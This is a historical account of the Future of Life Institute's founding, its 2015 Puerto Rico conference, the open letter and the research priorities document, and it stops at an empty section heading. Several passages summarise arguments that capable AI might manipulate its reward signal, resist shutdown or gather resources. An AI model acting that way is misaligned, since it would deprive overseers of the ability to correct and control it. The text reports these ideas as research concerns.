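# The Future of Life Institute's founding, first conferences and early AI safety grants, 2014 to 2017

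## AI safety before 2015 and the founding of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014. In its first three years, FLI held a private conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, published an open letter with a list of research priorities, ran the first open, peer-reviewed competition for AI safety grants, and drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, paid for most of the grants. In FLI's year-end review, *2015*, Conn (2015) wrote that the institute had helped a movement for beneficial AI to go mainstream.

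### Terms and the basic argument

AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, including harm from systems more capable than today's. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour match human intentions or values. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

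The argument that connects these terms came mainly from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives a compact version. It was published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose Open Philanthropy Project (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had just co-funded FLI's grants. According to the argument, intelligence does not by itself bring concern for people, and a very capable system could just as well have the goal of calculating digits of pi. Almost any goal, however, is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A system much more capable than humans, with a goal that leaves out something people need, might therefore take it from them without malice. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI that manages a factory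 has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, put the point more mathematically in an online discussion that GiveWell quotes. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution may be terrible even though the system did exactly what its designers asked. For example, a delivery planner scored only on speed loses no points for wasting fuel or endangering pedestrians. A more capable planner would exploit this flaw in the objective more thoroughly.

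GiveWell listed some of the ways this argument could fail. Losing control in this way seems to require a system that acts as an agent across many domains, predicting the consequences of its possible actions and picking the ones that score highest. Narrower systems, or tools that do not act on their own, might arrive first and change the situation, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012. A badly designed agent might also tamper with its own score. Progress past the human level might be slow enough to allow corrections, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from rivalling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell nonetheless held that high stakes combined with deep uncertainty favoured preparation, and published this judgement in August 2015, a month after FLI announced the grants.

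### The organisations and their budgets

Three small organisations did most of the dedicated work on long-term AI risk when FLI began. MIRI worked on foundational mathematics for aligning superintelligence. According to its review of 2014 (MIRI, 2015), it had one full-time technical researcher at the start of that year and four by the time of the review. It raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, about $250,000 of it from the Thiel Foundation. MIRI described its main difficulty as having very few people to work on the open problems it had identified.

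Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which had a broader subject. In its early years FHI consisted of Bostrom and three researchers, and its research agenda, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, mostly concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Existential risk was not yet an academic discipline. When FHI closed in 2024, it recalled that its topics had once led "a precarious existence at the margins of a single philosophy department". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was newer, and GiveWell could find no budget figure for it.

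FHI's annual budget in 2013 was about £700,000, or roughly $1 million. Together with MIRI's 2014 income, that comes to a little over $2 million a year for the two organisations with known figures, though FHI spent some of its share on subjects other than AI. Musk's $10 million donation to FLI was more than four times that sum. The comparison covers only organisations devoted to long-term risk. Computer scientists also used ordinary research funding to work on software verification, security and similar problems that bear on AI safety, but nobody counted that funding as AI safety spending.

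### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Mainstream AI researchers had already examined the long-term future of AI once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, commissioned a panel on the subject. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs and other prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun.

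The panel split into groups on long-term concerns, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, it met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, a technique for altering genetic material. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced a sudden new ability and a moratorium on experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

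The panelists were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But panelists also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted sharper definitions of an intelligence explosion so that its likelihood could be studied. The group on shorter-term challenges discussed privacy, malicious software that learns, and ways to make a machine's reasoning clearer to people. Much of that is AI safety under the definition above. Leading researchers had therefore considered safety before FLI existed, and they took several nearer problems seriously although they found the most extreme scenario improbable.

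The panel also had a lasting successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University, which commissions a major assessment of AI every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the idea directly to the AAAI discussions. He took the proposal to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. His sample list of eighteen topics for the study includes loss of control. Horvitz saw value in research that might either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or guide efforts to prevent them. He expected missed opportunities to use AI, for example in medicine, to continue to outweigh the concerns. A mainstream institution had therefore agreed to support continued study of the subject about six months before FLI's first conference, though with much less alarm than Bostrom or Yudkowsky would have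 wanted.

### Why AI researchers kept their distance

The warnings met skepticism partly because of who was making them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Novels and films about robots escaping control made the warnings harder to take seriously. Horvitz also raised a professional worry in a question for AI100, asking whether premature anxiety about machines could slow or shut down research that would otherwise benefit people.

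The two sides also argued about different claims. Russell complained that many critics were answering weak claims about machines spontaneously becoming conscious and turning evil, and ignoring the problem of badly specified objectives. GiveWell had looked for good counterarguments, including by asking senior computer scientists, and agreed with Russell. Its view deserves some weight, but it already thought the subject worth a funder's attention before it began looking, and few of the sceptics had published a full reply that anyone could assess. The two sides also differed in method. MIRI's work relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research did, so a machine learning researcher who accepted the concern might still have found little there to build on.

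Attitudes had begun to shift before FLI held any conference. Five years after the panel, Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. For half a century, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was now supplying it, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field. Selman was giving his impression rather than a survey result, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and his account suggests that technical progress helped change opinion independently of FLI. He added that researchers had no consensus on what to do.

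### The founding of FLI

The five founders, none of whom held a faculty post in computer science, were Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a popular science author, led the effort and had the widest connections. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, brought money, as well as links to both the risk organisations and the industry. Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a co-founder of CSER and a former investor director of the AI company DeepMind. Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and in 2015 launched Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts. An older version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* describes the other two as graduate students. Krakovna, a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad,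 was at Harvard and went on to organise meetings between machine learning researchers and FLI's grant recipients. Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was at Boston University, had a background in the social sciences and wrote about AI for the *Huffington Post*.

FLI's advisory board made up for some of that. Russell joined it, along with the geneticist George Church and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, had joined by January 2015. The actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman were there to advise on communicating science. The board drew partly on an existing circle of advisers. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, named Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to CSER.

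The new organisation relied on volunteers. Members met in the Boston area to propose projects, which ranged from improving Wikipedia articles on existential risk to bringing AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided the seed money. The tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show revenue of $201,329 and expenses of $22,410 for 2014, the year before FLI began giving out millions of dollars. They show no salaries or officers' pay in any year through 2020, but they do not list contractors' fees separately, so some people may have been paid that way.

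MIRI had decided in 2013 to concentrate on technical problems, and it credited FHI, CSER and FLI with public outreach, building coalitions and presenting the field to grantmakers. FLI was well suited to that work because it was close to Harvard and MIT. MIRI attributed the surge of public attention in 2014 mostly to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to Hawking and Musk, and to outreach by CSER and FLI.

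Sources disagree about the founding date. Wikipedia gives March 2014, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* repeats that date, citing Wikipedia. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May 2014, the month of the public launch. The March date presumably refers to the founders' private decision to set up the organisation. FLI had its name before the launch. That spring, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an essay that listed FLI among four small non-profits doing serious research on the risks of AI, and Eugene Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted that passage on April 22. Hawking, Russell and colleagues repeated the list in *The Independent* on May 1.

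FLI held its launch event in an MIT auditorium on the evening of Saturday, May 24, 2014. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) records a panel discussion, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", moderated by Alda. Church spoke on synthetic biology, the geneticist Ting Wu on personal genetics, and the business researcher Andrew McAfee on automation and economic inequality. Wilczek discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed long-term AI. Nobody on the panel was an AI researcher, and FLI had not yet gathered the people whose minds it later said it had changed.

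### Timeline, 2014 to 2017

The dates below follow Future of Life Institute and Conn, apart from the March founding date and the essay of spring 2014.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2014 | Founding of FLI, on Wikipedia's dating |
| April–May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their essay on AI risk |
| May 24, 2014 | FLI holds its public launch at MIT |
| January 2–5, 2015 | FLI holds its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico |
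| January 2015 | FLI publishes its open letter on research priorities; Musk donates $10 million for research grants |
| July 1, 2015 | FLI announces 37 grants worth about $7 million, with funding from Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| July 2015 | FLI publishes a separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons |
| January 3–8, 2017 | FLI holds its second AI conference, at Asilomar, which leads to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles |

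### The evidence and who wrote it

FLI and its funders wrote much of the record of these years. Participants' accounts come from invited guests, many of whom already shared FLI's concerns. The open letter and the principles show what people signed, but not how much of it they believed. FLI published the grant records, and Open Philanthropy, which had paid for part of the grants, wrote one of the main reviews of them. Surveys of AI researchers can show that opinion changed but not why, and counts of papers, researchers and money have the same limit. Institutional histories tend to come from insiders. Sandberg (2024) warned readers that his, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, would be neither unbiased nor complete. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that by its end essentially everyone there had signed the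 letter. The signatures are on record, but Conn gave no figures for opinion before the conference, and the 25 members of the AAAI panel had been discussing the subject six years earlier.

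## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference: attendance, programme and participants' accounts

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The guests included researchers who were building AI and people who had spent years warning about it. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Tegmark also described the goal in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's study guide. He wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects that could start right away.

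Wiblin and Harris (2022), in the podcast episode *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*, trace the conference to Tegmark's New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them. They date the resolution to January 1, 2015, which can't be right if it led to the conference, because guests arrived the next day. In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, the researcher Nate Soares recalled writing six papers for a technical agenda that MIRI compiled to prepare for the conference.

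### Design and funding

The scientific organising committee had eleven members, most of them prominent in AI. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Peter Norvig was Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard textbook. The other members were Russell, Rossi, the roboticist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Tegmark. Tegmark was the only FLI founder on the committee, though Russell and Rossi sat on FLI's advisory board. An invitation with these names on it was presumably more persuasive to AI researchers than one from MIRI would have been. Horvitz and Norvig appear neither in the group photograph nor in the booklet of participants' biographies, so they may have lent their names without attending.

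Seven local organisers handled the practical work, and four of them were founders of FLI. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also listed one of its own people as an organiser and an author of the research priorities document. FLI credited Tallinn, CSER and itself with funding and organisational support. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, named only Tallinn as the funder, and as CSER's executive director he was in a position to know. The money therefore came from people who were already worried about AI. As a guide to the scale, FLI later told Open Philanthropy that its next AI conference would cost at least $150,000.

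FLI admitted no media and did not make the conference public until it was over. It also applied a modified version of the Chatham House Rule. Under the usual rule, people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. FLI instead barred participants from sharing anyone's talk or statements without permission, but published the participants' names itself. Slides are available for 13 of the 17 talks on the programme, but not for Musk's or Hassabis's. There is no public record of the discussions.

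On both full days, the programme included more than two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach" after lunch, followed by coffee and short reports from the breakout groups.

### The programme

The conference had four themes, and Saturday morning began with a review talk on each. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on law and Brynjolfsson on economics. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. Russell covered the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session, usually with a few 20-minute talks and a panel discussion.

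The economics session on Saturday evening was about how to gain the most from AI while limiting the harm to the labour market. Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had spoken at FLI's launch, gave a talk, as did James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford. The panel included Robin Hanson, an economist with ties to FHI, and Scott Phoenix, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious.

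On Sunday morning Hassabis, Dileep George of Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University spoke on human-level AI. They were to consider whether, when and how it would arrive, for example through ordinary engineering or by copying a human brain in software. The organisers left questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon.

The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its questions included the likely outcomes, whether people could contain the resulting system, and whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI with benign goals, was feasible. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks. The panelists included Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, a novelist and retired computer scientist who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era". None of the listed speakers was a public opponent of the idea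 of an intelligence explosion. As co-chair of the 2009 panel, Selman came closest to representing the sceptics, but his talk reported a change of sentiment among AI researchers.

Monday morning's talks covered law and ethics. According to an example in the programme, makers of self-driving cars that halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a moral psychologist at Harvard, Heather Roff Perkins, who studied autonomous weapons at the University of Denver, and David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, joined the panel with Calo and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker.

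Only one of the four themed sessions was mainly about superintelligence. Researchers who found the idea far-fetched could still contribute to the other three, and they had spent two days with the other guests before the contentious session began. This was probably good design, but it makes the outcome harder to interpret, because people who left agreeing that AI raised important problems might have been thinking of unemployment or legal liability.

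### Who attended

FLI's caption to the group photograph lists 79 people. Its booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 entries. The booklet leaves out seven people in the photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, and includes five who are not in it, so the two together list 84 people. The table sorts the 77 by main affiliation. Some could go in more than one row. Tallinn, for example, was a founder of two of the organisations in the first row as well as a funder, and Krakovna was still a doctoral student.

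| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and founders of FLI, FHI, MIRI and CSER | 20 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Tallinn, Krakovna |
| Google (including DeepMind) and Vicarious | 13 | Hassabis, Legg, Ilya Sutskever, George |
| Professors of AI and cognitive science | 11 | Russell, Dietterich, Mitchell, Rossi, Sutton |
| Specialists in economics, business, law and ethics | 11 | Brynjolfsson, Manyika, Calo, Greene |
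| Doctoral students and other early-career researchers | 5 | Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Owain Evans |
| Donors, investors and grantmakers | 5 | Musk, Luke Nosek, Howie Lempel |
| Others | 12 | Vinge, the neuroscientist Christof Koch |

Four of Google's eleven people worked in law, policy, communications or social impact rather than research. That leaves about 18 established AI researchers from universities and companies, slightly fewer than the 20 people from the four existential-risk organisations. The AI researchers were senior. Dietterich and Rossi headed two of the field's main scientific bodies, Mitchell had founded Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and Russell and Sutton had each co-written a leading textbook. Sutskever, then at Google, co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others at the end of the year.

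Funders also attended. Nosek belonged to the circle of investors around PayPal, and Lempel investigated global catastrophic risks for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project. Musk announced his $10 million gift within two weeks of the conference, and several attendees, including Bostrom, later received part of it.

### What participants reported

In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Tegmark recalled being advised to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom's session began, he said, "people were ready to listen to each other". The article contrasted the outcome with the sceptical Asilomar meeting of 2009. Its reporter had interviewed several participants, but the description of the mood came from Tegmark, who hosted the conference.

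Soares went further in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), where he wrote that he had arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the conference the turning point of the year, and expected some people to look back on it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. The consensus he described is weaker than the claim he had come prepared to defend, since a person can agree that many challenges lie ahead without accepting that superintelligence is a serious risk. Soares was running MIRI by then, and he published the post the day before it opened a fundraiser. He also told MIRI's donors that their earlier support had helped bring about the change. His account also reports that Russell and Selman had both become research advisers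 to MIRI in the weeks before he wrote, which is easier to check than the mood at the conference.

Open Philanthropy, which sent staff to the conference, gave a more measured judgement when it explained a later $100,000 grant to FLI. It thought the event was well organised and had drawn prominent people who were new to AI safety, and that it "seemed to lead many" of them to treat the subject with more respect. This account is the most useful because it deals specifically with newcomers and presents the effect on them as an impression. Open Philanthropy was also willing to criticise FLI on the same page, where it doubted that FLI's news operation would improve press coverage or that its nuclear weapons campaign would change policy. But it had already put more than $1 million into the 2015 grants, and FLI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

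GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about AI risk, and it paused that inquiry when it heard about the conference. It looked for good counterarguments in Puerto Rico and elsewhere but found none, although at the conference it could only hear from people FLI had invited.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was more cautious than Soares. Writing within a month of the conference, he said that the meeting, the research before it and the support for the open letter that followed "may make this a pivotal moment". He noted that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. Like Selman, he attributed the timing to recent technical progress, which had suddenly made distant effects on society seem pressing. The New Yorker gave the same explanation for the difference between 2009 and 2015. If they were right,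 many of the guests were already changing their minds when they arrived, and the conference helped them discover that their colleagues were too. That could still have mattered a good deal, because researchers who privately take a risk seriously may not work on it while the subject looks disreputable.

None of these four witnesses was a mainstream AI researcher. Tegmark organised the conference, Ó hÉigeartaigh directed an organisation that supported it, Soares worked for MIRI, and Open Philanthropy was a funder already interested in the subject. They could report their impressions of the AI researchers, but not what those researchers had believed before they came.

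### Doubters and missing evidence

There is no known published account by an unimpressed participant. The nearest thing to dissent comes from Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist who sits in the front row of the group photograph, but he commented on the pace of AI and not on the conference. In October 2014 Poggio predicted that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, but he conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing.

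Two better-known sceptics whom the magazine interviewed, Oren Etzioni and Edward Feigenbaum, appear in neither attendance record. Etzioni had used the term "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss dystopian views of AI, and Feigenbaum had called it "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had served on the AAAI panel, are also missing from both records. FLI may have invited some of these people, but none of the four took part in whatever agreement the guests reached.

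The New Yorker also mentions a survey at the conference on how long it would take for AI to reason indistinguishably from a human being. The magazine printed no results, but reported that Sutton gave a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never happen. Answers about timing would reveal little about how concerned the guests were, because someone can expect human-level AI soon and think it harmless. Nobody is known to have asked the guests about risk both before and after the conference, which would have been easy with about 80 people in one hotel. The lack of published complaints is also weak evidence, because a guest who thought the weekend a waste of time had little reason to write about it and, under FLI's rule, could not have repeated what anyone else said without permission.

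## The 2015 open letter and research priorities: what they said and who signed

The conference's main written product was an open letter, which FLI published on January 11, 2015, six days after the guests left Puerto Rico. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is only four paragraphs long. It came with a much longer document of the same title, in which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI gave examples of the research the signatories wanted.

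### The text of the letter

Most of the letter is about progress. According to the letter, AI researchers had concentrated for about twenty years on building intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in their environment. Shared theory, more data and faster computers had brought successes in speech recognition, machine translation and other tasks. Small improvements were now worth large sums of money, which attracted more investment. The possible benefits included an end to disease and poverty. The only suggestion of harm is a mention of "potential pitfalls" that research should help people avoid.

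In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner and ended by saying that researchers could already start on concrete problems.

The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not occur in the letter. Its signatories did not endorse a date for human-level AI, a limit on research, a new law or a sum of money. People could therefore sign it for very different reasons. A roboticist who thought superintelligence was a fantasy might want better ways to verify self-driving cars, while Yudkowsky wanted a solution to alignment before anyone built a system that could take control. Both wanted more research, and the letter did not specify how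 to divide it among problems. The reference to the AAAI panel probably helped too, since it presented the work as continuing what the field's own scientific society had begun.

### Short-term research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) turned the letter's general request into a list of topics. FLI's János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft. More than a dozen of the conference's organisers and guests, including Hassabis, Horvitz and Dietterich, commented on it. AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the paper and the letter in its Winter 2015 issue.

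The short-term half begins with economics, including which jobs machines will take over first, whether automation will concentrate income, and whether policies such as a basic income would help. The part on law and ethics covers liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and how to define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them. These topics closely follow those of the conference, and the references include work by seven of the eight people who spoke there on economics and law.

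The computer science part sorts the ways in which a system can fail to behave as intended under four headings.

**Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). For example, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, checked it mathematically against a formal specification. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. AI makes these proofs harder because a robot's designers only partly know its environment and because a learning system keeps changing. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that a system's error will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but most of them depend on unrealistic assumptions and even then require impractically large amounts of data.

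**Validity** means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). When it does, either φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. Its designers should have made a clean floor the goal. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

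**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating a system. Russell and colleagues wanted software without exploitable flaws such as the Heartbleed bug, as well as machine learning methods that detect intruders and malware.

**Control** means that people can still correct a system after it starts operating ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The example is a self-driving car, which may need to hand over to a human driver at the right moment.

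People could support any of this without believing in superintelligence. None of the fifty works cited in the short-term half is by MIRI or Bostrom. They include a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible way to make them safe.

### Long-term research priorities

In the half on long-term research, Russell and colleagues argued that further research is worthwhile now if there is a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They compared this to home insurance, which people buy although their house will probably never burn down. They also warned against confident predictions, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

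"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then applies the same four headings to harder problems. Under verification, it considers systems that rewrite themselves. Ideally, such a system would prove that each new version is as trustworthy as the last. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so a self-rewriting system cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does is trustworthy.

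Under validity, the main problem is how to give human values to a system that acts across many domains. Writing the values out by hand looks impractical, since nobody can even turn a body of law into a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable system may manipulate its reward signal instead of doing the task.

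In its section on security, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested "containers" for AI systems that nobody can yet trust, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its section on control returned to the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, citing Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Researchers at MIRI and FHI called a system that does not resist correction "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought work on designing one looked tractable.

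The table sorts the main items by the literature that the authors cited for them.

| Heading | From computer science and engineering | From writers on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proofs about software, control theory, guarantees for learning algorithms | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Errors in specifications, inverse reinforcement learning, decisions with limited computing power | MIRI's problems in logic and decision theory, indirect ways to specify goals |
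| Security | Software without exploitable flaws, detection of intruders and malware | Containers for untrusted AI systems |
| Control | Division of tasks between people and machines | Resistance to shutdown, gathering of resources, corrigibility |

The long-term half of the paper cites at least eight papers by MIRI researchers, including the technical agenda that MIRI had prepared for the conference. The research problems MIRI worked on appeared beside operating systems and self-driving cars in the magazine of the field's main scientific society, a considerable gain in standing for such a small group. Russell and colleagues were cautious about the intelligence explosion. They quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" along with its request for more research, and suggested that new work could extend or criticise MIRI's approach.

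### Who signed, and when

More than 70 people had signed the letter by the day of its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds of signatures. Another early report, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, put the number at more than 1,000. The total was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine* went to press with its reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It reached 8,600 by the end of the year, according to FLI's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). The counter on FLI's page stood at 11,251 in September 2026, so about three-quarters of the signatures date from the first year.

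These totals are a poor measure of support among AI researchers, because people from outside the field could also sign. The magazine's editors noted that the signatories included filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. FLI counted AI and robotics researchers separately for its later letter on autonomous weapons, but its annual report has no such figure for this one.

Signatories of the letter from universities included Russell, Dietterich, Selman, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and Yoshua Bengio of Montréal. Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, also signed. Signatories from companies included DeepMind's three founders, Norvig and Sutskever of Google, Horvitz and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker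 Nvidia. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had led the development of deep learning, and none of them is in the conference photograph, so the letter reached important researchers whom the conference had not. Etzioni signed too, despite his scorn for dystopian views of AI. Most of the people near the top of FLI's list of prominent signatories are AI researchers, while Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

The printed lists better support the claim that most people at the conference had signed by its end than Conn's statement that essentially everyone had. Of the 79 people whom the Future of Life Institute names in the photograph, 64 are among the early signatories printed in *AI Magazine*. The other 15 include Sutton, Hanson and McAfee. Some of them may be on the complete list, which the magazine did not print.

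Signing the letter took little effort and committed nobody to changing their research. Selman, the fourth signatory listed, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the letter was meant to calm public hysteria and draw attention to near-term problems. He described an AI takeover as "not that big of a worry for us" and thought "a few people" could study it. Musk, who had signed the same four-paragraph letter, spoke that same week of scenarios from which civilisation would not recover.

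The signatures are good evidence that by January 2015 many senior AI researchers regarded research on AI's reliability and social effects as respectable and did not mind signing alongside MIRI's staff. They don't show what those researchers thought about superintelligence. The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which Hinton and Bengio also signed, is a better test of that because it refers to "the risk of extinction from AI".

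### Press coverage

Some of the best-known coverage misdescribed the letter. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, published on the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) wrote that experts were pledging to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control". BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* paired the letter with Hawking's warning a month earlier that AI could "spell the end of the human race". The signatories had in fact asked for more research and made no pledge to restrain it. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was more measured, but it attributed to the letter concerns about autonomous weapons and loss of control that appear only in the accompanying document.

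Popular Science called the BBC's headline a falsehood and complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Krakovna told the magazine that the focus on superintelligence alarmed her because FLI had wanted to show AI researchers as responsible. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's own announcement, still listed the CNET and BBC stories as sample coverage, and the annual report counted more than 1,000 articles that featured FLI and its members.

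When Musk announced his $10 million gift, Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. FLI existed to reduce existential risks, and the research document drew on Bostrom, Omohundro and MIRI for problems under half of its technical headings. The alarming reports correctly described the worries of some of the people behind the letter but misstated what the signatories had agreed to.

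### Dietterich and Horvitz

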